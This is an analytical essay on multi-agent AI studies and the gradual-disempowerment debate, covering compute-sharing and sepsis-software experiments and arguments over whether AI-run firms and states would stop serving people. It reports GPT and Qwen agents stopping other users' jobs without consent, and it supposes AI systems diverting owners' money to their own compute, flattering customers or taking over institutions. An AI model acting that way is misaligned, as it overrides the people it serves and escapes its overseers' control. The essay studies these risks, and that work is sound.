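In 2021 nobody could test how AI agents with different owners would deal with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. The study used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, programmers had to merge their code before a deadline, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed joint orders or bookings.

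| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

*Average results when the agents in a team could send each other messages. The first two settings show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the clinic shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to make way.*

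In the group orders, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams failed in different ways. As the groups sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Opus 5 never did this, although runs with such interference usually scored higher.

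These results support Critch's point that agents working for different people can produce a worse result for the group than they would by coordinating. They fit less well with his picture of automated companies that cooperate very well with each other, since the agents here cooperated badly. Many of the failures were also due to incompetence. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message that contained the request. The computing budget also had no prices, so an agent with an urgent job couldn't outbid one with a trivial job, as a company in a market could.

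Simple rules closed many of the gaps. Three added instructions raised Claude Opus 5's success in the clinic from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's rate. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank the computing jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users also beat the single agent. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared systems that arise on their own may have no one in a position to write such rules.

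Christiano asked Critch how a company could be misaligned if every AI system inside it was aligned, and a second experiment bears on that question. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

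Teams made much worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Claude Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. Each programmer on a team tended to stay within its own part of the work. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem if they did notice. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

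So a group of well-behaved agents can produce something that none of them would have built alone, because no agent is responsible for the whole. This answers Christiano's question, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the same behaviours explained much less. The study covered only Claude models, in teams that shared a single goal.

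Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, which brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. A company could easily do the same for its shareholders' interests. But Critch argues that companies taking this kind of care would lose out to competitors, and neither experiment tested that, because careful teams could not lose business to careless ones.

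## Gradual Disempowerment: what happens when the economy no longer needs people

Christiano's main objection to the production web was that a company whose AI systems served its owners would keep paying those owners. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues released in January 2025, starts with workers instead. They presented a shorter version as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies serve people largely because they depend on people's work, and that this reason would disappear if AI could do the work more cheaply.

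### Implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "implicit alignment" for cases where an institution serves people because it needs them. A hospital that needs nurses, for example, has to pay them enough to live on, even if nobody intends this result. People also steer society explicitly, for instance by voting, but Kulveit and colleagues think even this works partly because institutions can't function without people.

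In the economic argument, AI systems take over more and more work, so households earn less and can buy less. Firms also let AI systems decide what to invest in and which suppliers to use, so fewer people influence these decisions as employees. Firms then have less reason to make what people want, and production drifts towards whatever helps firms grow. None of these steps requires an AI system to seek power or conspire with others.

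Earlier machines also replaced workers, who mostly found other jobs. A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, noted that the writer Maxwell Tabbarok had compared the new fear to the old mistake of thinking an economy has a fixed amount of work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could outperform people at almost everything, including any new jobs. Some work might remain for people, but it might not pay enough to live on. If an AI system can do an hour of bookkeeping for 10 cents, no firm that can use it will pay a person much more than that.

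Another commenter asked why modern economies support so many people who don't work, such as pensioners and children. But these people live among workers who have parents and children of their own and who expect to grow old, so their treatment is weak evidence of how people would fare in a society that needs nobody's work.

### Why firms would adopt AI anyway

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures to adopt AI. Competition pushes firms to replace workers and managers once their rivals do. AI is also easier to scale up than labour, because a company can copy a trained system quickly but needs years to train a surgeon. Regulation favours AI too, since employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that don't apply to software. Finally, people and firms stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to do better, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. If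 students stop training as radiologists, for example, hospitals may have to rely on AI even if it turns out worse than expected.

All four pressures depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. A war or a political backlash could interrupt it and give institutions time to adapt, but the pressures would return once progress resumed.

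Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer, but their share of influence over the economy shrinks. Fast growth and falling prices could hide this loss. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs or take any meaningful part in economic decisions. For example, AI-run firms might outbid them for land and energy in markets too fast and complex for anyone to follow.

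David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment," told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that people might live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. The danger would come once that economy had doubled enough times to make land or power scarce. Keeping an acre for a small group of people might then look selfish if the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

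### Why states and culture might not help

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and culture, like the economy, serve people partly because they depend on them, so AI would make all three serve people less well. A state that gets its revenue from AI profits and its security from machines has less reason to listen to citizens. Culture has depended on human minds to create and spread ideas, which limited how harmful those ideas could become, and AI could remove that limit. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The state could tax AI and give people the money, but they would then depend on the state for their whole income just when it needed them least. Kulveit compares this kind of answer to a shell game, because people who hear about the economic problem point to the state as the solution, and those who hear about the problem with the state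 point to culture or back to the economy.

Oil states are a partial test of how governments treat people they don't need. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on oil revenue have little incentive to look after their citizens, and says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent much of their oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services for citizens while giving them little political power. Their example suggests that a state can go on supporting people whose taxes it doesn't need, but doesn't show that it would if it needed no workers or soldiers either.

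### Would lost wages mean lost demand?

A hypothetical economy has a yearly income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. AI then takes over all the work, so wages fall to zero, but total income stays the same.

| | Before automation | Firms pay out everything | Firms keep 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments to human owners | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Income that firms keep and reinvest | 0 | 0 | 80 |
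| Spending that households direct | 100 | 100 | 20 |

If people own all the firms and receive all the income, human demand still directs the whole economy, although former workers without shares have no part in that demand. If automated firms keep and reinvest 80% of the income, households direct only 20%. Wages are zero in both cases, so the loss of wages alone can't explain the loss of human demand.

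People can still control profits that firms retain. Companies already keep part of their profits, and shareholders can benefit because they own a more valuable company. If the owners could demand the 80 whenever they liked, it would be their savings. People lose control of the money only if the owners can't get it back or can't tell what the firms are doing with it. A government could also tax the retained 80 at 50% and pay the proceeds to households, which would raise the spending they direct from 20 to 60.

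### The objection from ownership

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique apparently by Tom Davidson, focuses on this gap in the argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Davidson saw no reason competition would force them to give it up. An owner can let AI systems maximize profits unsupervised and still keep the proceeds.

AI systems might earn wages, but Davidson thought competition could push these down to the cost of running the systems, because firms can quickly build more computers. The systems would then have nothing to save. If they earned 50 in the example and spent it all on computing time, the money would go back to the people who owned the computers. If AI wages stayed above running costs, governments could take more than half of them in tax.

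One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the argument about low wages would also imply that monkeys have nothing to fear from the human economy, because people would multiply until they all lived at subsistence level. Companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs and build lasting advantages. Davidson accepted that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way, but pointed out that the human economy has never been geared towards selling to monkeys, whereas an AI economy would have rich human customers.

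The same co-author suggested that AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and business spending, which Davidson found interesting. Suppose a system running a company wanted more computing power for itself. It could buy the computing power as a business expense and avoid any tax on AI income. The system would then be a source of non-human final demand even though it legally owned nothing. But it would be spending the owners' money against their wishes, so it would not be intent-aligned with them.

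Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would have to rely on it more. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more than they do now, since property already depends on the state. A co-author answered that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. This is a good answer, and it applies to anyone living on dividends or state payments once wages are gone.

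Davidson had suggested reducing this dependence by having the state tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. Households would then have their own income and wouldn't need new payments each year, but they would still need the state to protect their investments.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge gives a historical reason to doubt that owners would keep their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. Because industry needed huge investments, the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to profit. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or irrelevant.

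Millidge argues that this happened partly because the most valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways. Aristocrats could have invested in these, but much of the growth came from new firms that were hard to identify in advance and often needed little outside money. Index funds have the same problem today because they mostly hold established companies. Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of their land. They knew what a field would yield to a farmer, but not what a factory on it would earn, so the industrialist kept the difference.

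Small losses of this kind would add up. If existing owners lost 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they would have half left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value in practice. If they lost 50% of their share per round, they would have about 3% left after five. He adds that managers usually know far more about a company than its investors do, so owners could lose practical control before they lost ownership.

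But the industrialists who replaced the aristocrats were also people, so human demand still directed the economy. For the comparison to work, AI systems would have to keep what they earned, as the industrialists did. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that independent, although he expects some to appear through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy. In a related point about alignment, a commenter argued that aristocrats would probably have kept most of their position if the share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them had matched the aristocrats' share of the capital.

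The historical record also doesn't clearly support the argument. Commenters pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, while others replied that this average includes only families that survived revolutions and land reform. Duvenaud thinks that English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, whereas Millidge thinks that many of their descendants are better off than they would otherwise have been. He expects something similar for people, who could live far better than today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

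Some people would accept human disempowerment. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett asked whether it might be good from an impartial point of view if it happened peacefully, as few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy. Duvenaud would rather people stay in control and decide for themselves, since they could still choose a future run by AI if it were better.

### Would a few people stay in control?

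The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), expected AI to be fairly decentralised, with plenty of human ownership, and saw no reason to think that AI systems would collude against people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, correctly replied that the argument doesn't require collusion. He thinks that companies and governments will have to let AI systems act on their own or lose to rivals that do. Like the production web, this explains why owners would stop making decisions but not why they would stop receiving the profits, so it doesn't refute Cowen's point about ownership. When Kulveit wrote his follow-up essay, he guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously.

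Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence, but he expects it to go to a small number of investors, executives and officials, not to AI systems. Like Carl Shulman in the debate about the production web, he thinks truthful AI advisers would warn the few leaders who matter, and he counts the heads of the main AI companies among them. He guessed that everyone losing power even though alignment had been solved was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues similarly couldn't see how shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt politicians would all fail to get rich.

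Kulveit replied that AI systems will serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge of them. His example was Britain's tax office, HM Revenue and Customs, which grew out of bodies that had collected customs for the king since about the 13th century. Early kings had a real say in how this money was spent. The office still collects it in the king's name, but he can no longer spend it. A government's AI systems could likewise serve the state while every official merely approved their decisions.

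This reply shows that intent alignment is ambiguous. If a company's aims differ from its owners' aims, a system can be aligned with the company and still ignore all its owners. But Kulveit's example doesn't show that this would happen peacefully. As another commenter noted, English kings lost their power after one was beheaded and another overthrown, which looks more like an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the systems' goals.

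A co-author answered that leaders might not want to. Someone could accept a deal that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left his AI system in charge, and rivals would have to make similar deals to keep up. Leaders also often listen to bad advisers now. Davidson gave some weight to a related argument of his own, that companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers preferred flattery, and then start believing their own products. He still thought it unlikely to go that far.

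Duvenaud has conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income from the machine economy.

He told Wiblin that in the most likely future, people gradually lose some influence and then an alignment failure or a faster takeover happens. But it may matter little to someone who lives on wages whether power ends up with AI systems or with a few hundred shareholders, since she has lost her influence either way.

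### Remedies and measures

Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, with the money going to people, and limits on what AI systems may own and which markets they may enter. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent a person's interests and keep up with faster competitors. They regard the limits as stopgaps, because holding AI back means giving up more as it becomes more capable. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

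Mowshowitz supports the taxes but asks how a government would separate AI income from human income once most people act on AI advice. He also doubts that ownership limits could be enforced, since an AI system could own cryptocurrency or pay a person to hold assets for it. These problems are real, but tax authorities already deal with hidden owners and shell companies, and a rule that fails in some cases can still leave people owning most wealth.

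The timing of a policy may matter more than its design. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for taxing AI early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI-run corporations with human owners, also relies on politics to prevent disempowerment, on the grounds that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit would probably call this another example of the shell game, but it is a reasonable answer as long as elections still decide who governs.

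To detect the problem early, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, along with how much AI systems spend without human supervision. The first measure would miss the most important difference in the example above, because AI does all the work, and so has the same share of GDP, whether firms pay out everything or keep 80. The second comes closer, but it would also count groceries bought by a loyal shopping agent. A better test would be whether owners who asked for their money back could get it.
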